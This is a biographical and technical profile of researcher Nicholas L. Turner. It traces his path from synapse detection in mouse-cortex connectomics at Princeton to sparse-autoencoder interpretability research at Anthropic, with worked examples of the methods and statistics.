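# Nicholas L. Turner: from mapping brain tissue at Princeton to interpretability research at Anthropic

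## Who is Nicholas L. Turner, and how did he come to Anthropic?

Nicholas L. Turner, who often goes by Nick, is a computer scientist at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. He works on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Before that he spent most of a decade in connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, first as a doctoral student in Sebastian Seung's group at Princeton University and then at Zetta AI, a company Seung co-founded.

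Turner's career is interesting mainly because it combines neuroscience with interpretability research. Interpretability researchers borrow much of their vocabulary from brain science, and Anthropic has described its own work in those terms. "We're taking inspiration from neuroscience," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025). The comparison is fairly literal for Turner, who wrote software that finds synapses in mouse cortex and has since coauthored papers that trace circuits inside language models. Most of these papers have many authors, some of them dozens, so his individual contribution is much harder to establish than the outline of his career.

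### Psychology and brain imaging, 2007–2014

Turner studied psychology before moving into computing. The curriculum vitae he posted in April 2021 lists a bachelor's degree in psychology from Stanford University (2007–2011), where he was also a teaching assistant in introductory psychology and in statistics (Turner, 2021). From 2011 to 2014 he held a research fellowship for recent graduates at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

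He spent the fellowship with Karen Berman at the National Institute of Mental Health, part of the NIH. On his personal site, Turner describes two projects there. In one, he studied the white matter (roughly, the brain's long-distance cabling) of children with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. He used diffusion-weighted imaging, a form of MRI that detects the movement of water along nerve fibres. In the other, he analysed how grey matter volume varies across typically developing volunteers. Conference posters followed in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 he coauthored an article in *Translational Psychiatry* on how variation in one of the genes linked to Williams syndrome, together with proneness to anxiety, predicts how part of the prefrontal cortex responds to unpleasant social images.

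MRI of this kind shows the brain in coarse detail, with each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, typically measuring a millimetre or more on each side. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that Turner and his later colleagues mapped contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

### Connectomics at Princeton, 2014–2021

Turner began a doctorate in computer science at Princeton in 2014 and earned a master's degree there in 2016. He joined the group of Sebastian Seung, a professor of neuroscience and computer science whose laboratory had been applying neural networks to microscope images of brain tissue since 2007.

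This research is about the connectome, which Seung (2022), in *Petascale connectomics and beyond*, defines as a directed graph with neurons as the nodes and synapses as the edges. A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends them along a thin fibre, the axon. At a typical synapse, a narrow gap called the synaptic cleft separates the sending neuron from the receiving one. Drawing the graph means following every fibre to its end and deciding, at each cleft, which cell is on which side. Fibres and clefts are so small that researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and it can image only thin slices. The McGovern Institute's *all the connections* (2025) describes one such image as "a jumble of bits and pieces of cells". To find the wiring, a person or a program must follow each piece through thousands of neighbouring images.

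The largest project Turner took part in is described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), a paper Turner co-authored with many others. The team cut a block of mouse brain into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several sections in a row would break the fibres that ran through them. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to produce two petabytes of images. Software stitched and aligned these into an electron microscopy (EM) volume, a three-dimensional image of the tissue detailed enough to show single synapses.

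The next step was segmentation, which labels each voxel with the object it belongs to. A convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, estimated whether a cell boundary was likely to lie between neighbouring voxels, and a clustering program joined the voxels into whole cells. Other networks marked the synaptic clefts and assigned each one its sending and receiving neuron, using a method that Turner had developed. People then corrected the mistakes, which matter because a single false join fuses the wiring of two cells. The automatic step had left 7,050 objects that each contained more than one neuron, 17,753 neurons in all. By September 2024 proofreaders and correction programs had made more than a million edits, but people had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons.

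Most of Turner's graduate work, he writes on his site, went into detecting synapses and assigning them to neurons, and he built the software system that did this at scale. The laboratory also used the system to identify mitochondria and cell nuclei. Seung Lab's *Team & Contribution* credits him with "Synapses detection and partner assignment" on a separate zebrafish project. He also worked on sorting the ganglion cells of the mouse retina into types. Between October 2019 and March 2021 he presented his research at the Janelia Research Campus, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Samsung's AI centre in New York, among other places. He also helped teach Princeton's courses on functional programming and advanced programming techniques.

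He gave a preliminary talk on his thesis on 22 December 2020. According to Princeton's announcement, his system had by then detected over 300 million synapses in the largest connectivity map anyone had extracted with electron microscopy. Princeton scheduled his defence, which it calls the final public oral, for 17 November 2021 over Zoom. The title was "Connectivity inference for petascale neural circuit reconstruction", where "petascale" means that the images take up petabytes of data.

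Princeton University named Turner's adviser, Seung, as an examiner, along with the computer scientist Jia Deng and Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University. It named Barbara Engelhardt and R. Clay Reid of the Allen Institute as readers. Princeton led the mouse cortex project with Baylor and the Allen Institute, so the committee included people who had supplied the data. The thesis covered the shapes of retinal cells, the synapse system, two analyses of mouse visual cortex, and a prototype program for finding errors in reconstructions. The notice gives the planned date of the defence but not the date Princeton conferred the degree.

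The abstract begins with the hope that reconstructing circuits will "improve our understanding of biological and artificial intelligence". Many people in his field shared this hope, so it is not necessarily an early sign of where Turner was heading. The US intelligence community's research agency helped pay for the mouse project through a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. Princeton Engineering's *For the first time, scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice* reports that the agency's stated aim was to "reverse engineer the algorithms of the brain" for use in machine learning. Turner's later work makes little use of the idea that studying brains can help engineers build better AI, and draws more on the habit of taking a network apart to see how it works.

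### Zetta AI

After Princeton, Turner stayed in connectomics for a while. Zetta AI, which Seung founded with his former student Thomas Macrina, does the most laborious parts of the mapping for other research groups: aligning the images, tracing the neurons and proofreading the results. The company says on the site of Princeton's Keller Center that it wants to make circuit mapping cheap enough to become a common tool. Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, which lists Turner among the group's former graduate students, says that the lab has shut down its own EM image analysis and is "passing the baton" to Zetta.

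Zetta AI was a small firm. Inknowvation's *Zetta AI LLC*, a profile from a database of US small-business research awards, lists a founding year of 2017 and five to nine employees, and names only Turner under key people. The company had still reconstructed a cubic millimetre of cortex for the Allen Institute and the nerve cord of a fruit fly for Harvard Medical School by 2022.

Turner's role there is less clear. Inknowvation's *Infrastructure automation for connectomic image analysis* names him as principal investigator on an NIH grant of $497,283 that ran from September 2022 to February 2024. The grant was for automating work that Zetta's engineers still did by hand, such as loading and aligning new images and collecting difficult examples for retraining the networks. But NIH RePORTER's *Infrastructure automation for connectomic image analysis*, the agency's entry for the first year of the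 same grant, names Macrina. The company may have changed the investigator in the second year, or one of the databases may be wrong. Inknowvation's company profile may well draw on the same award data, in which case it is not an independent check.

The grant's dates don't reliably show when he worked at Zetta, because he was already publishing with Anthropic before the grant ended. His site lists the Zetta job between Princeton and Anthropic, without a title or year. That order suggests he stayed at most two years, if he started after his defence.

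### A reading group, and a second kind of circuit

During the same period, Turner ran what he calls a "(somewhat) regular" reading group on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research organisation that, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), exists entirely as a chat server anyone can join. The organisation had become known for openly released language models, but it also had a section for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, with discussion of new papers and reading groups for beginners. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* mentions an interpretability reading group among these but doesn't identify who ran it.

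The subject was new to Turner's record, though perhaps closer to his earlier work than it looks. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions in the text. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every prompt.

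Programmers don't choose the weights of these models, so they can't readily say what the weights do. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes such models as "grown" rather than coded by hand. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. Single neurons are an awkward starting point because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers use as a unit of analysis and that often matches a concept people recognise, such as a particular city or a line of faulty code. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce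 some behaviour.

A researcher who moves from connectomics to interpretability no longer has to work for the wiring diagram. Seung's group spent years obtaining one for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. An interpretability researcher with access to a model has the complete wiring on the first day, since the weights are stored in a file, and can record every activation on any prompt as often as needed. The researcher still has to work out what the parts mean. Connectomics faces the same problem once the wiring is mapped. "The connectome is not necessarily the neural code," Tolias said of the finished mouse map.

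Turner's description of the reading group also contains the most direct statement of his priorities. He writes that the group discussed interpretability research "with a focus on work relevant to AI existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. He ran the group, so he presumably had a say in that focus, and it suggests that concern about catastrophic risk, as well as curiosity about networks, drew him to the field. But this is one clause on a personal page, and EleutherAI's leadership used much the same language about minimising existential risks. The clause also doesn't indicate how likely he thinks such a disaster is, or how much he expects interpretability to help.

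### Anthropic, from 2023

Turner had joined Anthropic by 4 October 2023, when the company's interpretability team published a paper he co-authored on finding features in a small language model. Work on that scale usually takes months, so he probably arrived earlier. The team's informal bulletins from that year don't show when. He isn't among the seven people who signed the note on superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), or the three who signed the one on toy models in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). But these were short notes signed by whoever had done the particular piece of work, so he could easily have joined by then without signing either.

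By March 2024 his name appears in the bulletins on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where the team publishes. He is credited with Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Adam Pearce on a section called "Research By Other Groups", a selection of recent work from outside the company.

As of April 2026, his site gave his position as member of the technical staff, a title Anthropic uses for both engineers and researchers. His published work there has stayed in interpretability, including 2025 papers on tracing circuits. The *Selected publications* list on his site includes none of this work. Its five papers are all in connectomics, and the latest is from 2022.

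## What did he build and find in mapping brain tissue?

Four of the five papers on Turner's list present, use or review a method for deciding which neuron sends signals and which receives them at a synapse. The fifth, published in *Cell* in 2018, is about the ganglion cells of the mouse retina, which carry the retina's output to the brain. In his thesis abstract, reproduced in Princeton University's *Nicholas Turner will present his FPO* (2021), Turner describes his retinal work as an analysis of cell shape alone, with statistical tests to check whether a proposed cell type is valid.

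The shapes of neurons aren't enough to make a wiring diagram. Neurons in cortex are packed tightly and touch in many places where they have no synapse. Even where there is a synapse, the outlines from the segmentation don't show which way the signal travels.

Human experts work this out from the image. On the sending side, they look for vesicles, small round packets that gather near the cleft. The receiving side often has a dark thickening along its membrane and usually belongs to a spine, a thorn-like bump on a dendrite. In a review of the field, *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images*, Lee, Turner and colleagues (2019) call this manual work infeasible for large volumes. They add that images of the usual resolution don't show electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, so the resulting maps contain only chemical ones.

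### Drawing the two partners

Most earlier programs took an image and an ordered pair of neurons and decided whether the first sent signals to the second at a given synapse. Another procedure had to propose the pairs, typically using thresholds that people set by hand. In *Synaptic Partner Assignment Using Attentional Voxel Association Networks*, Turner, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead had a network take one synaptic cleft and draw the two neurons that meet there.

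The network is convolutional. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the voxels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. A filter that responds to a dark membrane therefore responds to it anywhere in the image. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier layers, which lets them respond to larger patterns, such as a cluster of vesicles beside a membrane. Turner's group used a variant of the U-Net, a design that shrinks the image to take in more context and then enlarges it again to produce a score for every voxel.

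A separate network first finds the clefts. For each cleft, the program cuts out a block of image 80 by 80 by 18 voxels in size, centred on the cleft. At the resolution the group used, that is just under a micrometre across and about half a micrometre deep. The program adds a mask, a second block of the same size with a 1 at every voxel of this cleft and a 0 everywhere else. The mask is the "attentional" part of the name, since it marks the synapse the network should work on when several lie close together. The network then returns two blocks of scores for how likely each voxel is to belong to the sending neuron and to the receiving neuron, respectively.

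The program then uses the segmentation to identify the sending and receiving neurons from the scores. It considers only neurons that overlap a slightly enlarged copy of the cleft. It averages the sender scores over each neuron's voxels in the block and picks the neuron with the highest average as the sender, then does the same with the receiver scores to pick the receiver.

Suppose that three neurons, A, B and C, all overlap the enlarged cleft, and that the network produces these (invented) scores:

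| Neuron | Voxels in the block | Average sender score | Average receiver score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| B | 15,000 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| C | 80,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The program records a synapse from A to B. If it had summed the sender scores instead of averaging them, it would have recorded C as the sender, because C fills most of the block and its low scores add up to 9,600, against 9,100 for A. The older approach could need six runs for this cleft (A to B, B to A, A to C and so on), while this network needs one.

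The group trained the network on images of mouse somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. They had two small labelled volumes, of 512 by 512 by 100 and 512 by 512 by 256 voxels. The smaller volume and the top 100 slices of the larger one served for training, the next 56 slices for validation and the bottom 100 for the test. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss, which for one voxel is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

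where *p* is the network's score and *y* is 1 if the voxel really belongs to the neuron in question and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.9 for a voxel that does belong costs about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

The network made no errors on 163 test synapses. Turner and colleagues compared it with two yes-or-no classifiers. One followed a method that Toufiq Parag and colleagues had published in 2018 and got 97.5% right, with four errors. The other, a version that took the plain cleft mask as input, got 96.9% right, with five errors. Turner and colleagues say the test set is too small for the difference to be statistically significant. They then ran the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen synapses from the full dataset to find harder cases. They checked 81 places where the methods had disagreed and 81 clefts that the detector had missed. Turner's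 network made three mistakes on these 162 synapses and the Parag method made four.

The argument for the new method is therefore mostly convenience. It runs once per cleft and needs no hand-tuned step to propose pairs, although the authors concede that a smaller network might be enough for the yes-or-no task, which could cancel the saving in computation. When they combined cleft detection with partner assignment, most of the differences between systems came from cleft detection. They tested the method on well-stained tissue with two partners at each cleft. In other animals, a cleft can have several partners. For those cases, the authors proposed keeping every neuron whose average score passes a threshold, but they had only preliminary results.

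### From 163 synapses to millions

The next dataset was a block of mouse visual cortex, about 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group processed it and lists two programs from Turner's public repositories. PyTorchUtils trains the networks that find clefts and assign partners. Synaptor processes the cleft network's output, which is only a score for each voxel.

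To identify synapses, the software keeps the voxels that score above a threshold, joins those that touch and discards any cluster smaller than 50 voxels. It assigns partners separately in each chunk of the volume, so a cleft that crosses a border can receive two assignments. The software then keeps the one from the chunk that contains more of the cleft. It also merges two detections if they link the same pair of neurons and lie within a micrometre of each other. The final count was 3,556,643 synapses.

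Of the clefts the detector found, 93.0% were real (its precision), and it found 90.9% of all real clefts (its recall). Many of its early false alarms were around blood vessels, so the group gave it extra training examples of those. The partner network, retrained on this tissue, got all but one of 91 test clefts right (98.9%). But overall precision can mislead when researchers care about one kind of connection. When people checked 2,433 detected synapses between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, only 1,972 (81%) were correct. Both studies below use hand-checked synapses to analyze connections between these cells.

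Turner also trained the network that detected more than 2.4 million mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and he turned its output into separate objects. For cell nuclei, he probably worked only on the surrounding software, since the author contributions in the 2022 *Cell* paper credit a colleague, S.M., with training the nucleus network.

### Synapses, mitochondria and wiring in visual cortex

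*Reconstruction of neocortex* (Turner, Macrina and colleagues, 2022) used the same block, which came from a single 36-day-old male mouse. Turner is listed first among the 16 authors who contributed equally. He and Seung managed the analysis and writing. He also did the mitochondria analysis with help from others, while colleagues led the work on connection patterns and visual responses.

The authors measured how synapses are spread along the dendrites of 351 pyramidal cells. On the basal dendrites (those around the base of the cell), the number of synapses per micrometre of length peaks at just under two about 60 micrometres from the cell body, then falls by more than 15%. The number per unit of surface area hardly changes beyond that point, staying at roughly 0.33 per square micrometre. The authors suggest that cells may regulate their synapses to keep this density constant. This is plausible,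 but a constant density in images of dead tissue can't show that cells regulate it.

Stretches of dendrite with more mitochondria also tend to have more synapses (*r* = 0.37 across 9,198 segments). This would make sense if mitochondria supply the synapses with energy, but thicker dendrites have more of both. After adjusting for thickness, the correlation between mitochondria and the remaining variation in synapse density fell to 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of that variation. With so many segments, even this correlation is highly statistically significant, so the effect size is more informative than the *p*-value.

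Their analysis of connection patterns examined a long-standing claim that cortical wiring is far from random. One sign of this is that pairs of neurons connect in both directions more often than chance predicts. They analysed the 111 pyramidal cells whose axons extended at least 100 micrometres within the block. The probability that one of these cells connected to another was 5.4%. If all connections were independent, about 0.29% of pairs (0.054²) would connect in both directions, or around 18 of the 6,105 possible pairs. The actual number was about 29, or 1.63 times as many.

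This calculation assumes that every cell is equally likely to connect, but some cells make or receive many more connections than others. Turner and his colleagues therefore compared the circuit with random networks in which each cell kept its observed number of incoming and outgoing connections. The ratio of observed to expected two-way pairs fell to 1.37 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.07, *p* = 0.043). These networks also accounted for most of the apparent clustering among groups of three cells. The team concluded that "we should be careful about claims" that such patterns are highly non-random. The main uncertainty is that the edges of the block cut off much of each cell. The median dendritic tree was about 34% complete, and many axons left the block within 100 micrometres.

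Turner and his colleagues also had recordings of how some of the cells in the block responded while the living mouse watched moving patterns. For each of these cells, they divided the number of pyramidal cells in the block that connected to it by the length of its dendrites. Cells with more of these local inputs per unit of dendrite length responded more strongly to their preferred pattern (*r* = 0.44, *p* = 0.006) and had fewer trials with no response (*r* = −0.43, *p* = 0.007). The total density of synapses on a cell showed no such relationship, which suggests that the source of the inputs matters. The correlations held up in a test that shuffled cells with similar positions. Still, they come from 38 cells in one animal, and they don't establish that the local connections cause the stronger responses.

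### Do synapses come in two sizes?

Dorkenwald and colleagues used the same tissue to study synapse sizes. Turner was second author and one of nine equal contributors. Larger synapses are generally stronger, and most models of learning in neuroscience and AI let a connection's strength take any value. If real synapses instead switched between a small and a large state, that would constrain theories of how the cortex learns.

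Turner and his colleagues measured the volume of the spine head at 1,960 synapses linking 334 pyramidal cells. Earlier studies had found that cortical synapse sizes roughly follow a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but a sum of two bell curves fitted these measurements much better (*p* < 10⁻³⁹). One curve was centred near 0.04 cubic micrometres and accounted for 77% of the synapses, and the other was centred near 0.17.

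Two curves can fit the data well without showing two distinct groups, because curves that overlap enough merge into a single hump. Curves of equal height and width form two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The researchers therefore tested directly for two peaks, using the 160 cases in which one cell made exactly two synapses onto another. The result was *p* = 0.0425, which only just passes the conventional threshold of 0.05.

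The resemblance between the two synapses in each of these pairs is more persuasive. In the fitted model, 18% of pairs combine a small and a large synapse, compared with about 49% expected from the share of large synapses if the two were independent. The correlation between their small-or-large states was 0.64 overall and 0.75 for pairs more than 46.5 micrometres apart, so signals passing between neighbouring synapses are an unlikely explanation. After the authors subtracted the small-or-large component, they found no remaining correlation in size. They suggest that activity common to both cells sets the state of a synapse, and that much of the remaining variation comes from spontaneous fluctuation.

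The two peaks disappear when the analysis includes all excitatory synapses onto the same cells. The paper suggests this is because the added axons come from a mixture of cell types, each with its own range of synapse sizes. It favours a real switch between two states but calls the argument tentative, and says the states may be only "a convenient statistical description". Turner's thesis also reports only "some evidence that synapse size follows a bimodal distribution". This caution seems right, since images from one moment in one mouse can't show a synapse switching between states.

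### The cubic-millimetre map

For the cubic-millimetre map of April 2025, which Turner co-authored, Bae and colleagues used the kind of partner network he had introduced in 2019. The system detected 524 million clefts, almost 150 times as many as in the earlier block. Turner had already reported, in the preliminary thesis abstract in Princeton University's *Nick Turner will present his Pre-FPO* (2020), that independent evaluators judged his large-scale results highly accurate. In the 2025 paper, cleft detection had a precision of 96% and a recall of 89% when compared with 8,611 synapses that people had identified in 70 small samples. Partner assignment was 98% accurate on 191 synapses kept out of training.

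If those rates hold throughout the volume, the map assigns a wrong partner to around ten million synapses and misses about 60 million others. Finding the clefts is still the weaker step, as it was in the 2019 tests.

For many uses, broken axons are a bigger problem than either. A correctly assigned synapse reveals little about a circuit if the segmentation has separated the axon from its cell body. The automatic segmentation reconstructed dendrites well, and 99% of the inputs it assigned to a cell were correct. People still have to correct axons by hand. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, and one axon can take 100 to 1,000 edits. Turner's thesis prototype was an early attempt to find such errors automatically. The 2025 team used a program called NEURD, which made more than 164,000 corrections.

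With the larger map, researchers could again study how wiring relates to visual responses, this time in far more than 38 cells. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2024), which Turner also co-authored, examined whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. According to Bae and colleagues, this "like-to-like" principle holds across the layers of the cortex and across visual areas. By then other researchers had mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, partly with technology from the mouse project, but no one had yet published an EM volume containing even one complete area of a mammal's brain.

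## What did he contribute to finding features in language models?

Most of Turner's documented work on features has been checking them. The first paper he co-authored at Anthropic looked for a better unit of analysis than the neuron. He is one of its 24 authors, but not one of the five core contributors. The contributions statement credits him with helping to test whether people could interpret the features and whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons.

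In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny one-layer language model whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

The main suspected cause is superposition, in which each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed mix of activity across many neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can fit only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can fit far more at nearly right angles. The model can use these extra directions if few features are active at once, because the features then interfere little with each other.

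Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity, activations can be negative. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the layer's activity is (1, 0). Each feature's reading is found by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the first feature exactly. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own because it takes part in all three features.

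Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons fire at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is right in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two situations. The team therefore left the model as it was and looked for the features after training.

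### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's activity from a few active features at a time. Let *x* be the 512 activations for one token. The autoencoder computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

where *f* lists the feature activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training chooses the weights *E* and *D* and the offsets *a* and *b*. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The loss for one token is, up to scaling,

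‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part measures the error in rebuilding the activity. The second part, an L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activation, and λ sets its weight. With 4,096 features there are many ways to rebuild 512 numbers, and the penalty favours those that use few features. The columns of *D* have a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the columns.

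Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 8 billion sets of activations. In the run they studied most, it split the 512 neurons into 4,096 features. They set aside 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million, leaving 3,636. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, gives DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements as examples of what the features represent.

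The reconstruction is imperfect. When the team replaced the real activity with it, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A run with 131,072 features kept 94.5%. The team advises taking these percentages "with a significant grain of salt", partly because it expects a long tail of rare features that each explain very little.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reached the same method independently and published it a few weeks earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The features they reported included some that fire only on apostrophes. A member of that group wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, and that the overlap was a form of replication.

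### Features and neurons

The autoencoder would be useless if each feature simply matched a neuron. Turner, Josh Batson and Tom Henighan explored how best to check for this. One example in the paper is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires, rising to 98% at high activations. The feature's direction depends appreciably on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity best tracked the feature's over about 40 million examples responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

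They came to trust this second check more, since in earlier experiments, looking only at the neurons that contribute most to a feature's direction had occasionally missed a neuron that closely resembled the feature, perhaps because neurons differ in the scale of their activations. The contributions statement also lists Turner among those who worked to analyse many features in detail, but it doesn't list which features each person analysed.

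### The rubric

Turner and Adam Jermyn wrote the rubric for judging whether a feature is interpretable, based on the text the feature fires on and the next tokens it makes more likely. The scores in the last column are for an invented feature that fires on quantities in recipes.

| Step | What the rater does | Points | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms an interpretation ("quantities in recipes") | none | – |
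| 2 | Rates confidence in it | 0–3 | 3 |
| 3 | Rates how well the strongly activating tokens fit (one comes from a chemistry protocol) | 0–5 | 4 |
| 4 | Rates how well the promoted next tokens fit ("cup" and "tbsp" do, a few don't) | 0–3 | 2 |
| 5 | Gives a point if the promoted tokens that don't fit have clearly weaker effects | 0–1 | 1 |
| 6 | Rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 2 |
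| | Total | maximum 14 | 12 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because a feature with full marks at step 4 has no misfits to consider at step 5. A feature with a few weak misfits can therefore tie with a perfect one.

Many neurons look interpretable if a rater sees only the examples that activate them most. The team therefore divided each feature's or neuron's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and rated intervals separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form even a hypothesis about it.

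The gap is very large, but it depends on the judgement of one person, Jermyn, a core author who had helped write the rubric. Jermyn wasn't told which items were features, but a second rater might still have disagreed with the scores, and someone who knew the project well could perhaps have guessed which items were neurons.

The automated tests partly address this. The team had Claude write an explanation of each feature or neuron from 49 examples, then use only that explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples. Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also had to identify which next tokens each feature or neuron would promote. It averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

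A control experiment applied both tests to features that an autoencoder found in a model with shuffled weights. Shuffling destroys whatever the model has learned. On the activation test, the median score was higher for these features than for the real ones. Many of them fire on a single token, such as "file", so they are trivially easy to explain. On the next-token test, the features from the shuffled model scored no better than chance. The activation test therefore gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing. The next-token test is better evidence, because the autoencoder gets no information about how features affect the output. Steps 4 and 5 of Turner and Jermyn's rubric include that kind of evidence, and the manual scores were higher for the real features than for the shuffled ones.

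### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reports that the core results seem to replicate and that a significant fraction of his features were interpretable. Only 4% of them were well explained by a single neuron, while 92% were spread across many neurons, which supports the paper's view that most features are not individual neurons.

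But more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these used nearly the same direction to detect their input. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The direction reappeared when he retrained from a different random start, so he suspected it reflected something true about the model, but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced the autoencoder to avoid it, a similar cluster formed around a new direction.

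Adly Templeton, Batson and Henighan later offered a more mundane explanation in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They argued that the L1 penalty had killed off these features before they represented anything useful. As training made the features less active, they came to rely on a few neurons that are always weakly active and so constantly suppress them. The same neurons suppress all the dying features, so the features look alike. This would make the cluster a fault in the training method that wastes much of the autoencoder's capacity.

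### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is much simpler than a commercial one, and it wasn't obvious that features would be the right unit in larger models. In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner and Batson reviewed an attempt by Nanda and others to trace how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They wrote that it was "as yet unclear what the minimal interpretable unit will be" for such facts.

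By May the team had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activity halfway through the model (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. The features also affected the model's behaviour. When the team set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

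Turner is one of the 26 authors. He analyzed specificity, which measures how reliably a concept is present when its feature fires, with support from Jack Lindsey and Templeton and guidance from Jermyn and Chris Olah. He also helped write that section and made several of the diagrams. This time a model, Claude 3 Opus, did the rating. It scored roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored highly, and weak ones were less specific. The team had picked these four features because they were straightforward, but randomly chosen features also scored as more specific than neurons.

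One reader objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because the bridge feature mostly fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Turner's analysis is compatible with this objection. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the strongest activations affect the model most. That is a reasonable defence, but a monitoring system that treated every activation as a mention of the bridge would still raise many false alarms. The team also had trouble measuring how often a feature fires when its concept is present.

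Templeton and colleagues also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than it took to train the model. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Later doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who had worked to improve the method. The L1 penalty makes feature activations systematically too small. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design to fix this and similar problems. In 2025 several of the same Google DeepMind researchers, including Nanda, reported a negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did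 worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Turner's team at Anthropic kept working with sparse features, using cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits.

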